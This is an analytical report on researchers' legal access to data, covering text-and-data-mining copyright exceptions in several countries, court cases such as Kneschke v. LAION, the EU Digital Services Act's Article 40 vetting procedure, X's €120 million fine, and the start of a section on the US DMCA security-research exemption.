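In Japan, it is unclear whether a website's terms can ban otherwise lawful analysis. Oh-Ebashi explains that a court would first ask whether the terms bound the user, because the civil code excludes standard terms that are unfairly one-sided. Such a ban might be excluded, partly because users don't expect it. If the ban did bind the user, the court would then decide whether it was contrary to public policy. A Japanese study group concluded in 2022 that these bans could well be invalid, but that courts would have to look at the circumstances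 of each case. A well-funded company might accept the risk that a ban is enforceable, but a university's lawyers might prefer to buy a licence.

Singapore's override looks clearer. Section 187 of its act voids any contract term that would exclude or restrict the exception "directly or indirectly", in the words quoted by Legal Wires. But under section 244, a user who breaches a database's valid terms does not have lawful access, so lawful access can depend on which terms are valid. A plain ban on data analysis is void. It is less clear whether a term is valid if it permits only personal use, forbids access by any tool the owner hasn't supplied, or prohibits use that overloads the service.

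The Ministry of Law and IPOS, the country's intellectual property office, asked for views on such terms in a consultation that closed in October 2026. Their questions apply directly to the laboratory's download limit. An owner that may not forbid mining can still try to regulate how people connect to its service, and a strict enough rule has the same effect as a ban. But if courts voided every such rule, owners could not stop a careless user from crashing a server. The EU's necessity test handles this problem better than a list of valid and void terms would, though someone still has to apply it.

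None of these countries gives researchers general permission to break locks for mining. In Britain, a user whom a lock prevents from relying on section 29A can complain to the Secretary of State under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Schedule 5A* (1988). American researchers depend on a temporary exemption for text and data mining. Technology companies asked Singapore's government to let them break access controls for data analysis, but it refused. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the government reasoned that this would undermine the lawful access condition, which protects owners and encourages them to license works for AI training.

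In Japan, a technical barrier may count against the user in another way. Copyright Agency, an Australian body that represents rightholders, summarises official guidance on copying that unreasonably harms owners in *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright*. One example is copying a database for analysis when the owner sells licences for that use. The guidance extends this to data that the owner has tried to shield from AI training by technical means.

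### Do exceptions lead to more research?

Researchers probably do more data mining when they don't have to ask permission, and there is some evidence for this. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2015), in *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, used publication records to compare countries with different copyright rules. Data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research output in countries where academics needed the express consent of rightholders.

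This is a correlation between countries that differ in more than their copyright law. A country with permissive rules may also have a larger software industry, more money for computing or more researchers who work in English, the language of most large text collections. Publication records can also undercount mining, because academics who mine without permission have a reason not to report it. The comparison predates the 2019 directive, so it cannot show whether Article 3 has changed anything. A better test would follow the same fields before and after each member state adopted the exception, and compare fields that rely on subscription journals with fields that use open data.

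Fiil-Flynn and colleagues (2022) argue in *Legal reform to enhance global text and data mining research* that outdated copyright laws hinder text and data mining in much of the world. They call for legal reform but do not settle how much extra research it would produce. Counting papers would also miss the questions that researchers avoid because they expect a publisher to refuse.

### How courts read the exceptions

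The most informative European case on the research exception concerns a dataset for training AI. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, published a free collection of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions gathered from the web, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION after it downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check whether the picture matched its description. The agency's terms, written in ordinary language, prohibited using automated programs to download or scrape its content, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted*.

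The photographer lost in Hamburg's regional court on 27 September 2024 and again on appeal on 10 December 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *Robert Kneschke v LAION*, 2025). The appeal court held that both the research exception and the general one covered LAION's copying (Freshfields, *AI training copyright part 2*). The agency's prohibition did not work as an opt-out from the general exception because it was not machine-readable, and even a machine-readable one would not have affected the research exception.

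The court's decision to treat LAION's work as research is the more valuable part of the ruling for researchers. LAION is not a university, and it mined the images to build a resource for others, including for training generative AI, rather than to answer a scientific question of its own. If that interpretation is upheld, small non-profits that build datasets or tests can rely on the exception too. But Kneschke's case has gone to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may take a narrower view.

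The Hamburg rulings concern preparing a dataset. The first court did not decide whether a developer may copy works during training itself (Radeisen and Suilmann, *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*). In a later case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised, a Munich court held that the general exception did not cover memorisation, because lyrics that remain in a finished model no longer serve any mining purpose (Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). A laboratory that trains a model on journal articles should therefore check whether the model can reproduce them, even though the Munich ruling did not concern the research exception.

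By early December 2026, the EU's highest court had not yet ruled in its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, proposed that it not answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), his reasons were that nothing showed Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and that the publisher's right covers the "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training.

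The Advocate General nevertheless added that the general mining exception normally allows developers to train language models on protected works. This supports a broad reading of the word "mining", but the judges are free to disagree, and *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) cautions that some of its views on hypothetical matters are provisional. A provider may still infringe the publisher's right through its chatbot's answers if the chatbot gets round a paywall to fetch an article, or reproduces so much of the article's wording that the user no longer needs the original. Lawful access to the text matters here too.

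### No duty to supply

All these rules let researchers use material they can already access. The team that wants to know whether a chatbot deceives its users could rely on them to copy and analyse a large collection of conversations that users had posted online, along with the developer's published reports. In the EU, a contract term forbidding this research would be unenforceable.

The contract override in Article 7 would probably not help the team test the chatbot itself, because it applies to terms that conflict with the right to copy works for mining. A ban on bypassing a model's safeguards instead restricts how people use a service. The team also lacks lawful access to the model's internal activations and the logs of other people's conversations, so it cannot use the exception to mine them.

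This limit causes less trouble with journals, because publishers make money by selling access to articles. A university that can pay will usually get access, and the exception then stops the publisher from charging again for mining. Developers sell answers from their models, but most don't sell access to the activations or logs.

AI developers have gained a good deal from the broader exceptions. Japan and Singapore allow them to copy other people's works for training, and the EU's general exception does too if the Advocate General is right. None of these laws requires developers to let anyone study the models trained on those works.

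## How does the Digital Services Act oblige platforms to share data?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest online services to share data with researchers, who can get it in two ways. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask a platform directly for data already visible on its website or app. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator orders the platform to give approved researchers data that outsiders cannot see.

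Both routes cover only services that the European Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines. Under the Act, a service qualifies if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Its duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company of the designation. A chatbot therefore falls under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it, regardless of how capable its model is.

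### Public data

Platforms have had to share public data with researchers since February 2024, as Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. This includes the number of comments and shares that a politician's posts receive. Anyone can see these figures on a post, but a researcher may need them for a million posts, which is too many to look up one by one.

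The researcher applies to the platform, which decides whether she meets the conditions. People outside universities can qualify, including staff of non-profit organisations and people unaffiliated with any research institution. If she qualifies, the platform must give her access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible, but the Act doesn't set a deadline in days.

If the platform refuses a researcher's request, no regulator can make the request on her behalf. She can complain to a national regulator or to the Commission, but the Commission will not give an opinion on her case, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). It uses such complaints to look for systematic breaches. In Hohfeld's terms, she has a claim directly against the platform, but the platform is the first to judge whether that claim is valid.

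### Who can get non-public data

A Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that each EU country appoints under the Act, decides whether researchers can access non-public data. Article 40(8) sets seven conditions for this access, and four of them also apply to public data.

| Condition | What the applicant provides for non-public data | Required for public data too? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Affiliation to a research organisation | An employment contract or proof of another legal tie | No |
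| (b) Independence from commercial interests | A declaration about this project | Yes |
| (c) Disclosure of funding | The funder, the amount, and the type and length of support | Yes |
| (d) Ability to keep data secure and confidential and to protect personal data | A description of the risks and the safeguards | Yes |
| (e) Data and time frames that are necessary and proportionate, with results expected to serve the Act's research purposes | Reasons for the data and the period requested | Yes |
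| (f) Research carried out for those purposes | A description of the planned work | In part: the data may be used only to study systemic risks |
| (g) Free publication of the results | A commitment to publish within a reasonable period | No |

Condition (a) covers research organisations that fit the copyright directive's definition. It may also cover civil society organisations that do scientific research in support of a public-interest mission, so a campaign group with a serious research team might qualify. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish regulator, warns that disclosing a commercial interest is not enough to show independence. The guide leaves open whether a past grant from a platform would disqualify a researcher.

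The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU. The Act does not define the term exactly, but Article 34 lists risks that platforms must assess at least once a year. They include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression, and harm to elections, public debate or public security. They also include gender-based violence and harm to public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being. The risk must come from the service's design, its functioning or the way people use it. Vetted researchers may also study whether a platform's measures against these risks work, a purpose the Act does not mention for the public-data route.

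This list is broad, and Seiling and colleagues treat it as a minimum that research can extend. A study of how slang spreads among teenagers would probably not qualify for access, even with perfect data security, unless the team could connect it to one of these harms. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) points out that access depends on how the regulator in the platform's country understands systemic risk.

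Researchers anywhere in the world can request data under the Act, but only to study risks in the European Union. A Brazilian university could ask for data about an election in Poland, but not about one in Brazil. Van de Kerkhof worries that this could give universities under political pressure access to Europeans' personal data, and doubts that regulators have clear grounds for rejecting their requests.

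A researcher who demonstrates that she meets all seven conditions is entitled to approval. Under the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the regulator "shall grant" her the status of vetted researcher and send the platform a reasoned request, the formal order to provide the data. So she has a claim against the regulator before she has one against the platform. But the regulator has some room to refuse, because it must judge whether her request is "necessary" and "proportionate". The status covers only the project in her application.

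### An invented request

Suppose a team at a Dutch university suspects that a video app based in Dublin steers teenagers from fitness videos towards extreme dieting. The company changed its recommendation system last year to prevent this, and the team wants to know whether the change worked. The project concerns children's well-being and a platform's response to a known risk, so it fits the Act's purposes.

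Most of the procedure comes from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which supplements the Act with detailed rules. The European Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it came into force on 29 October. The Act itself sets the two 15-day limits in the table below.

| Step | Who acts or decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial check | Dutch regulator, if the team applies there | No separate limit; the time counts towards the 80 working days |
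| Full assessment, ending in a reasoned request or a refusal | Irish regulator | 80 working days from the application, but the regulator can extend this |
| Delivery of the data | Company | The date in the reasoned request |
| Request for an amendment | Company | 15 days from receiving the reasoned request |
| Decision on the amendment | Irish regulator | 15 days |
| Request for mediation | Company | 5 working days from that decision |
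| Choice of mediator and start of mediation | Company and Irish regulator | 20 working days from the mediation request |
| Mediation | Company and Irish regulator, with a mediator | At most 40 working days |
| Notice that access has started or ended | Company | 3 working days |
| Publication | Research team | A reasonable period after the research ends |
| Withdrawal of access | Irish regulator | At any time, after hearing the team |

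The team starts with the app's data catalogue. Every designated service must publish one that describes the data researchers may request, how the data is structured and how the company suggests sharing it. The company must update the catalogue regularly and should include data related to the risks it has identified in its own assessments.

In this case the catalogue lists viewing histories and recommendations but not the results of the A/B test in which the company tried its change on some users and compared them with others. The team may still request those results, because the catalogue does not limit what researchers can ask for. The European Commission gives A/B tests as an example of relevant data.

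The team decides to ask for four things:

- six months of viewing and recommendation histories for 50,000 Dutch users aged 13 to 17, without their names
- the results of the A/B test
- the scores by which the app estimates each user's interest in dieting
- the company's internal instructions to moderators about dieting videos

### The application

The team applies through an online portal run by the Commission. It has to explain why it needs, say, six months of data rather than three, and why public data would not be enough. If it could get some of the data elsewhere, it may have to show that the other source is unreliable or provides the data in an unsuitable format. Van de Kerkhof notes that this could require researchers to test the quality of a platform's public data before they apply.

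The viewing histories are personal data, so the team must also state its legal basis for using them under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and show that it has assessed the risks. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* recommends a formal data protection impact assessment even where it is unclear whether the law requires one.

Few academics can prepare all this alone. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejected application and advise researchers to treat an application as a legal one made by their university, with help from its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 74% of researchers said they had legal or contractual support, and the rest would find this stage much harder.

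The reasoned request must include a summary of the application, but this covers only the topic, the company's name and the data requested, so the company need not see the full research plan. An earlier draft of the rules also required an abstract of the project. Seiling and colleagues report concerns that a platform could use the abstract to tamper with the data before handing it over.

The team should settle its membership early, because everyone who will use the data has to meet the conditions, and a doctoral student who joins later needs a new application. To compare the app with a rival, the team has to apply separately for the rival's data.

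### From The Hague to Dublin

The team can apply directly to the Irish regulator or go through ACM, the Dutch regulator. The team chooses ACM, which checks whether the application is complete and appears to meet the conditions, then forwards it to the Irish regulator with an initial assessment. The Irish regulator must consider this assessment but makes the final decision, and the proceedings follow Irish law.

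A team that applies at home must therefore still meet Irish requirements. The Irish regulator reads documents only in English or Irish, so a Dutch employment contract needs a translation. Goanta and Iamnitchi failed to prove that they were full-time university researchers because their documents were in the wrong language.

The Irish regulator decides this case because the power to issue a reasoned request belongs to the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment or its legal representative. Most very large services are based in Ireland. Tech Policy Press' *Time to deliver* lists Meta, X, TikTok and Google among the companies the Irish regulator oversees.

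A single regulator that handles most applications can build expertise and treat similar requests alike, but it can also become a bottleneck. To spread the work, the Irish regulator encourages EU researchers to apply in their own country first. Researchers outside the EU apply to it directly. Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*.

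The 80 working days, about 16 weeks, start when the team submits its application, so any time ACM takes leaves less for the Irish regulator. The regulators have agreed among themselves on operational deadlines for each step, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The Irish regulator may consult independent experts and data protection authorities. It can also take longer than 80 working days if it gives the team its reasons and a new date. The rules set no maximum for the extension.

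### The order and the company's objections

If the Irish regulator approves the application, it sends the company a reasoned request and publishes an overview on the portal. The request sets the start and end dates for access and how the company must provide it. The company might send files to the university, or the team might work in a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers can analyse data but not take it away. The regulator would probably choose the secure environment, because the histories show what thousands of children watched.

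The choice of access method matters to the team because a closed system with too little computing power could make the analysis impossible. The operator of a closed system therefore has to document that it has enough computing power for the project. The team can suggest a method in its application but, as van de Kerkhof points out, has no formal part in later discussions between the regulator and the company.

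The company can ask the regulator to amend the request only if it does not have access to the data, or if giving access would cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, it must propose another way to give access, or other data that would be "appropriate and sufficient" for the purpose of the request.

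Suppose the company says it deletes viewing histories after 90 days, so it cannot supply six months of data. The regulator must consider whether the company has given evidence for this and whether the problem is permanent. The company might offer to save the histories of a new sample of users from now on. The team would then get its six months of data, but later than planned.

The company also argues that the A/B test results would reveal how its recommendation system works, and offers monthly averages instead. The regulator has to weigh how likely and how serious that harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. If the researchers can see the results only inside a closed system, the company's objection is much weaker. Averages might also hide the small group of teenagers the team is looking for, who see hundreds of dieting videos. Under the delegated regulation,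 commercial considerations are a reason to change how access is given, for instance by adding security, and not an automatic reason to refuse it.

A company that thinks the researchers should get no data needs a different remedy. It may have to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, within tight time limits, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* by the Irish law firm Matheson.

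If the regulator rejects the amendment, the company can ask for mediation. The company has to pay all the costs, and the regulator may decline to take part. The regulator can invite the research team to join. If the two sides agree, the regulator takes the agreement into account and changes the request where appropriate. If they don't, the regulator's last decision stands. Either side can also go to court at any point.

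This part of the procedure favours the company. If the Irish regulator refuses the team's application, it must give reasons, but the team, unlike the company, has no right to request an amendment or mediation.

### How long it can take

Seiling and colleagues calculate that the maximum periods total 175 working days, or close to nine months. Van de Kerkhof counts 150 because he leaves out the 25 working days for requesting mediation and appointing a mediator. Both totals treat the two 15-day periods as working days, although the Act gives them only in "days". If these are calendar days, the procedure takes at most about 33 weeks, plus public holidays.

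Seiling and colleagues see these time limits as an advantage because researchers can plan around them and platforms cannot delay the process indefinitely. That is true of amendment and mediation, but the regulator can extend its own assessment, and a court case could add much more time. The total also excludes the months a team spends preparing its application. A researcher on a two-year contract could easily be halfway through it before seeing any data, and van de Kerkhof warns that some researchers may receive data only after their funding has ended.

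### After the data arrives

The company must supply whatever the team needs to understand the data, such as codebooks that explain each variable and logs of changes to the system. It may not stop the team from using standard analytical tools or make the team delete the data early, unless the reasoned request includes those restrictions. Without these rules, a company could technically comply while making the data useless.

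The team may use the data only for the approved project. It must apply again to keep access for longer or to investigate a second question. It may not show the data to other researchers or to a journal's reviewers. A reviewer of the dieting study could check its methods and code, but another team that wanted to repeat the analysis would have to apply for the data itself. The EU's copyright exception for research makes it easier to verify results.

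The team must publish their results free of charge while protecting the rights of the app's users. Article 40 gives the company no right to approve the findings, so the team is in a stronger position than some evaluators of AI models are under their contracts with developers. However, the regulator may consider a proposed non-disclosure agreement when it sets the terms of access, so the team should check whether the agreement would restrict what they can report.

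The Irish regulator must end access, even after it has begun, if an investigation shows that the team no longer meets the conditions, for example because a member has taken a paid role at a rival app or the university has failed to secure the data. The investigation may start from information from others, which could include the company. The team has a right to respond before the regulator cuts off its access.

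### Gaps in the rules

Researchers' main difficulty is that they must request specific data without knowing what a company has. Catalogues need not be complete, so they don't solve this. Van de Kerkhof compares a catalogue to a restaurant menu, since researchers may request data that isn't listed but have to guess what the platform can provide. Seiling and colleagues suggest comparing catalogues with a platform's other documents and with presentations by its employees. The published overviews of reasoned requests should also help, because each shows later applicants some of what a platform holds.

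A company may also object that it does not have the data. The Dutch team cannot search the company's servers to check whether it really deletes viewing histories after 90 days, and Van de Kerkhof thinks the regulator would have little opportunity to verify this either. But Article 40 also lets the regulator demand data to check whether a company is obeying the Act, and require it to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. These powers could expose a false objection, if the regulator has the staff to use them within the 15 days it gets to decide.

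What counts as "data" is also disputed. Van de Kerkhof finds it unclear whether researchers can obtain internal policy documents or inferred data, which a platform works out about its users instead of collecting directly. Seiling and colleagues treat internal documents as covered, and the Irish regulator says in its guide that researchers may request any type of data if they meet the conditions.

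The team's request for the dieting scores looks fairly strong, because the delegated regulation's examples include data used to personalise recommendations. Its request for the instructions to moderators is less certain. The examples mention data on "content moderation systems and processes", which could include written instructions, but a company could reply that a policy manual is a document rather than data. The examples appear in the regulation's introductory recitals, which help courts interpret the rules but do not themselves create duties.

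## What have researchers obtained under the Digital Services Act?

Researchers have obtained some public data under Article 40, often after long delays and with large parts missing. Accounts from September 2026 conflict over whether any regulator had approved a request for non-public data, but the better evidence suggests none had.

### Applying for public data

Each platform runs its own application process for public data. Seiling and colleagues found in 2025 that Snap's form had 8 questions and Meta's had 55. Meta also asked for applicants' phone numbers and dates of birth, although neither shows whether someone meets the Act's conditions. Some researchers reported that platforms rejected them for living outside the EU. Others had long exchanges in which a platform kept asking them to narrow their project and request less data.

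Few applicants seem to get everything they ask for. Between March and May 2025, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed 116 researchers, 27 of whom had applied to a platform's existing access programme. Two received all the data they requested, 16 received some and nine did not get what they requested. The regulator found respondents by asking its contacts to pass the survey on, so the sample isn't representative, and some of the programmes may have been voluntary.

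Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in September 2026 that many applications under Article 40 had failed or were still under review, and that few had succeeded. Weller was drawing on the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a monitoring project that Seiling and colleagues help to lead.

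### How X treated researchers

The most detailed figures concern X, formerly Twitter. Most come from preliminary findings that the European Commission sent the company in July 2024 and restated in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025).

Until spring 2023, Twitter (now X) gave thousands of academics free access to its posts through an API, which lets software request data automatically. The company then ended this free access and directed researchers to its commercial service.

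| Way of getting posts | Price | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's academic programme, until spring 2023 | Free | 10 million |
| X's commercial "Basic" tier | $100 a month | 10,000 |
| X's commercial "Pro" tier | $5,000 a month | 1 million |
| X's programme under the Act, from November 2023 | Free, if X approved the application | 1 million |

Between April and November 2023, researchers stopped or cancelled more than a hundred projects, some of them EU-funded, because of X's new prices. Some of this happened before Article 40 began to apply to X on 28 August 2023, so X did not break the Act in every case. Researchers who later regained access could not fully make up for the lost time, because posts containing disinformation or hate speech often disappear within weeks.

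X said that researchers could have requested free access by email that autumn, but it had not told them about the address. It opened an application form on 9 November 2023 and received 143 applications by the end of the year. It approved none of them before 26 January 2024, and by 8 May only 12 researchers had gained access. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports, citing the Commission's decision, that X accepted 4.7% of requests. If that rate covers the period up to 8 May, X had received about 255 applications by then.

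Three X employees reviewed the applications alongside other duties. They rejected some on the ground that the project was not "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission replied that this word limits what researchers may use the data for and does not require a narrow project. It listed 12 rejected applications that appeared to qualify and examined four of them in depth. These examples do not show how many of the other rejections were wrong. Applicants could not easily tell whether their own rejections were wrong, because X mostly sent standard rejection emails and did not read the replies.

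X also rejected at least two applicants because they worked outside the EU, although the Act does not let platforms refuse researchers for that reason. X knew from the start where they worked, but questioned one of them for four months before rejecting the application.

Researchers faced further limits after X approved their applications. X gave them about six months of access, regardless of how long their projects were. One had asked for access until September 2026 and received it until 30 June 2024. As that date approached, he was still negotiating for a larger quota. Another had written a cautious proposal meant to be "impossible" to reject, but X still asked three times for confirmation that the study would cover only misinformation about elections. X's terms also largely prohibited scraping (using a program to copy data from a website), so researchers could not simply collect the posts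 themselves.

Other researchers never applied, because colleagues had told them that X refused almost everyone. The approval figures therefore leave out some of the people X's conduct affected.

The Commission found X in breach, although X argued that it had answered applicants quickly, given reasons to everyone it rejected, and reasonably balanced applicants' interests against its own without guidance from the Commission.

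### The fine and X's plan

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) attribute €40 million of this to X's failures on researcher access in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the other two breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, which deceived users and exposed them to scams, and its public archive of advertisements, which was too opaque and unreliable for outsiders to examine.

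The Commission's detailed reasoning became public in January 2026, when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released an inconsistently redacted copy of the decision and presented it as proof of censorship, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

X had 90 working days to propose remedies for the advertising archive and researcher access. Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that X's first proposals were inadequate and that the Commission accepted a revised plan on 15 July 2026. X promised to screen applications faster and more accurately, give eligible researchers free access, and change its terms so they no longer prohibit those researchers from scraping public data. It has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan, and must then submit an independent audit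 to the Commission. If X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited more than three years since Article 40 began to apply to it.

The board of national regulators that advises the European Commission judged X's action plan insufficient overall, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

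Bekavac and Palmieri see two more weaknesses. X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining the amount. It also agreed to lift only the contractual ban on scraping, so it could still block researchers' programs by technical means. Copyright law leaves a similar gap when it overrides a publisher's contract but not its digital locks.

X appealed the fine in February 2026, and the appeal continues despite the plan, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has announced it will join X's effort to overturn the fine. If X wins, the promises it made to researchers could also lose their legal basis.

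### What Meta's and TikTok's tools leave out

In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. A company can respond to such findings before the Commission reaches a decision. It can then avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes, or risk one of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

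Meta and TikTok both have research tools that approved applicants can use. In a published study, Bekavac and Palmieri used this access to examine how much of what users see is available through the tools. During the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, they ran their own accounts on Instagram and TikTok and recorded every post that the platforms recommended. They then searched for the same posts in Meta's Content Library and TikTok's Research API.

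Almost half the Instagram posts (49.35%) were missing because Meta's library covers only accounts with a minimum number of followers, and Instagram had also recommended posts from smaller accounts. New posts could take up to four days to enter the tools, so stories and live streams, which disappear after 24 hours, never appeared.

On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some of the harmful posts that TikTok removed had already received millions of views. Researchers who study how such material spreads need a record of it, even if the platform had good reason to remove it.

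The tools also left out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok sends to a user's browser, and Meta's supplied 100 of 236 for an Instagram post. Many of the missing fields may interest only engineers, but others recorded whether the platform had labelled a post, marked it as AI-generated or shown it to fewer people. Without these, researchers can learn much less about the platform's own actions than about its users' behaviour.

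Meta's limit of 1,000 queries a week restricted research further, since the comments on a handful of popular posts could use it up.

These percentages come from the researchers' own accounts during two election campaigns, so they may differ for ordinary users at other times. The comparison also depended on scraping, which gave the researchers an independent record of what the platforms had shown. A researcher with only the official tools could not have found out what data was missing.

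### Suing X in Berlin

Some researchers have gone to court instead of waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, wanted X's public data to study online debate before Germany's election in February 2025. It and the Society for Civil Rights, a German association that brings test cases, sued X. Euronews (2025) reported that the Berlin Regional Court ruled in their favour in less than 72 hours.

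DRI later lost that case because the court ruled that it had waited too long to sue. German courts grant urgent orders only to applicants who act quickly, usually within one or two months of learning about the problem. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, who work for the two organisations, write that DRI learned from this. When DRI asked X for data about Hungary's 2026 election, it set strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

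The first issue in the second case was where DRI could sue. EU law normally requires a claimant to sue a company in the country where it has its seat, which for X is Ireland. Litigation there is expensive, and few research projects have a budget for it. A different judge at the regional court dismissed DRI's application on the ground that German courts lacked jurisdiction. On 17 February 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It treated the refusal of data as a tort, a civil wrong, which allowed DRI to sue in Germany.

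The appeal court then rejected X's other objections. X had argued that only individuals could count as researchers, and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. The court found that an organisation can qualify, that DRI had described adequate data protection, and that its request for six months of public posts was proportionate. It ordered X to give DRI access through X's API, without a quota, until 30 June 2026.

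The ruling lets researchers ask a court to review a platform's decision on their claims for public data. *Data access under the DSA*, published by Hausfeld, the law firm that helped to represent DRI, describes the judgment as final and as confirming an individual right that researchers can enforce in Germany. But other German courts do not have to follow it. In an October 2026 update, Peers still considered the case law unclear on whether individuals can enforce the Act against platforms in court. A ruling from the EU's highest court would settle the question for all member states.

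Private enforcement worked faster for DRI than the Commission's proceedings, which began in December 2023 and led to an accepted plan only in July 2026. But it helps only the organisation that sues, and urgent orders suit election studies better than studies without a deadline. A researcher may also lose the chance of an urgent order by spending months answering a platform's questions.

### Requests for non-public data

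The procedure for requesting non-public data opened on 29 October 2025, and researchers have applied far less often than they planned. In the Irish survey, 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications within a year, 448 of them in the first six months. By 19 May 2026, Digital Watch had counted only 49 applications received by regulators. Survey respondents could give a high estimate without doing the months of preparation that a real application takes.

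Weller said in September 2026 that regulators were questioning applicants over several rounds and had not approved anyone yet. But Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote the same month, in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access. The non-profit, which studies automated systems, is investigating whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites.

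AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* gives Weller limited support. It says that the organisation sent a request to the German regulator in the first week of the new rules, and does not mention an approval. Vermeulen and Lemoine may therefore have mistaken an application for access. But the announcement dates from the time of the application, so it cannot rule out a later approval. If Weller is right, regulators had not sent any platform a reasoned request either.

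Under the standard limit of 80 working days, AlgorithmWatch should have had a decision by about early March 2026, although the regulator may extend the limit. AlgorithmWatch wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the AI summary and stay on Google, which Google is best placed to answer. It had tried to use Article 40 once before, for a study of chatbots ahead of the June 2024 European Parliament elections. It sent that request on 17 February 2024, the day it expected the procedure to begin, but the detailed rules took another 20 months.

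Weller also described the platforms' data catalogues, which are meant to guide applicants, as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

### How ready researchers are

The Irish survey gives some idea of why researchers might hesitate to apply, though the regulator does not present it as a formal scientific study. Of the respondents, 82% came from academic institutions and 28% from Ireland. They answered before the Commission had adopted the detailed rules.

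Most of the researchers had some of the support they would need. Seventy-nine percent had access to a data protection officer or someone similar, and 57% said they knew the EU's data protection law very well. But only 39% had access to a secure processing environment.

Funding was the most common obstacle, named by 58%. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications, and 21% had none. Almost half (47%) worried about the application process, and 45% worried about meeting the legal requirements.

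A further 43% feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying the platforms. Some had reason to be afraid, because X had already sued several civil society researchers who criticised it. The regulator can publish guidance to help researchers with the paperwork, but it cannot guarantee that a platform won't sue them.

Fifty-five percent of respondents expected to request data about how platforms' systems work or how the companies govern them. Much of that information is missing from the public-data tools that Bekavac and Palmieri tested, so these researchers depend on requesting it through regulators.

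## What does the US exemption for security research protect?

The US exemption for security research lets people break the digital locks on software they can already get, such as the program that runs a car they have bought. It protects them only from legal claims for breaking a lock on a copyrighted work.

Congress created that claim in 1998, in section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Lawmakers feared that people would make vast numbers of perfect copies of films and songs, so they gave legal backing to the encryption and passwords that owners used to prevent this. But copyright also protects software, so a carmaker that encrypts its braking software gets the same protection as a film studio. A researcher who decrypts that software to look for a dangerous fault may break the law even if she doesn't infringe any copyright.

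### Locks and tools

Section 1201 bans circumventing any technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), circumvention includes decrypting a work, or avoiding, removing or disabling its lock, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if people normally need to enter information, such as a password, or apply a process to reach the work. Owners can claim up to $2,500 in statutory damages for each act of circumvention, and wilful circumvention for profit is a crime.

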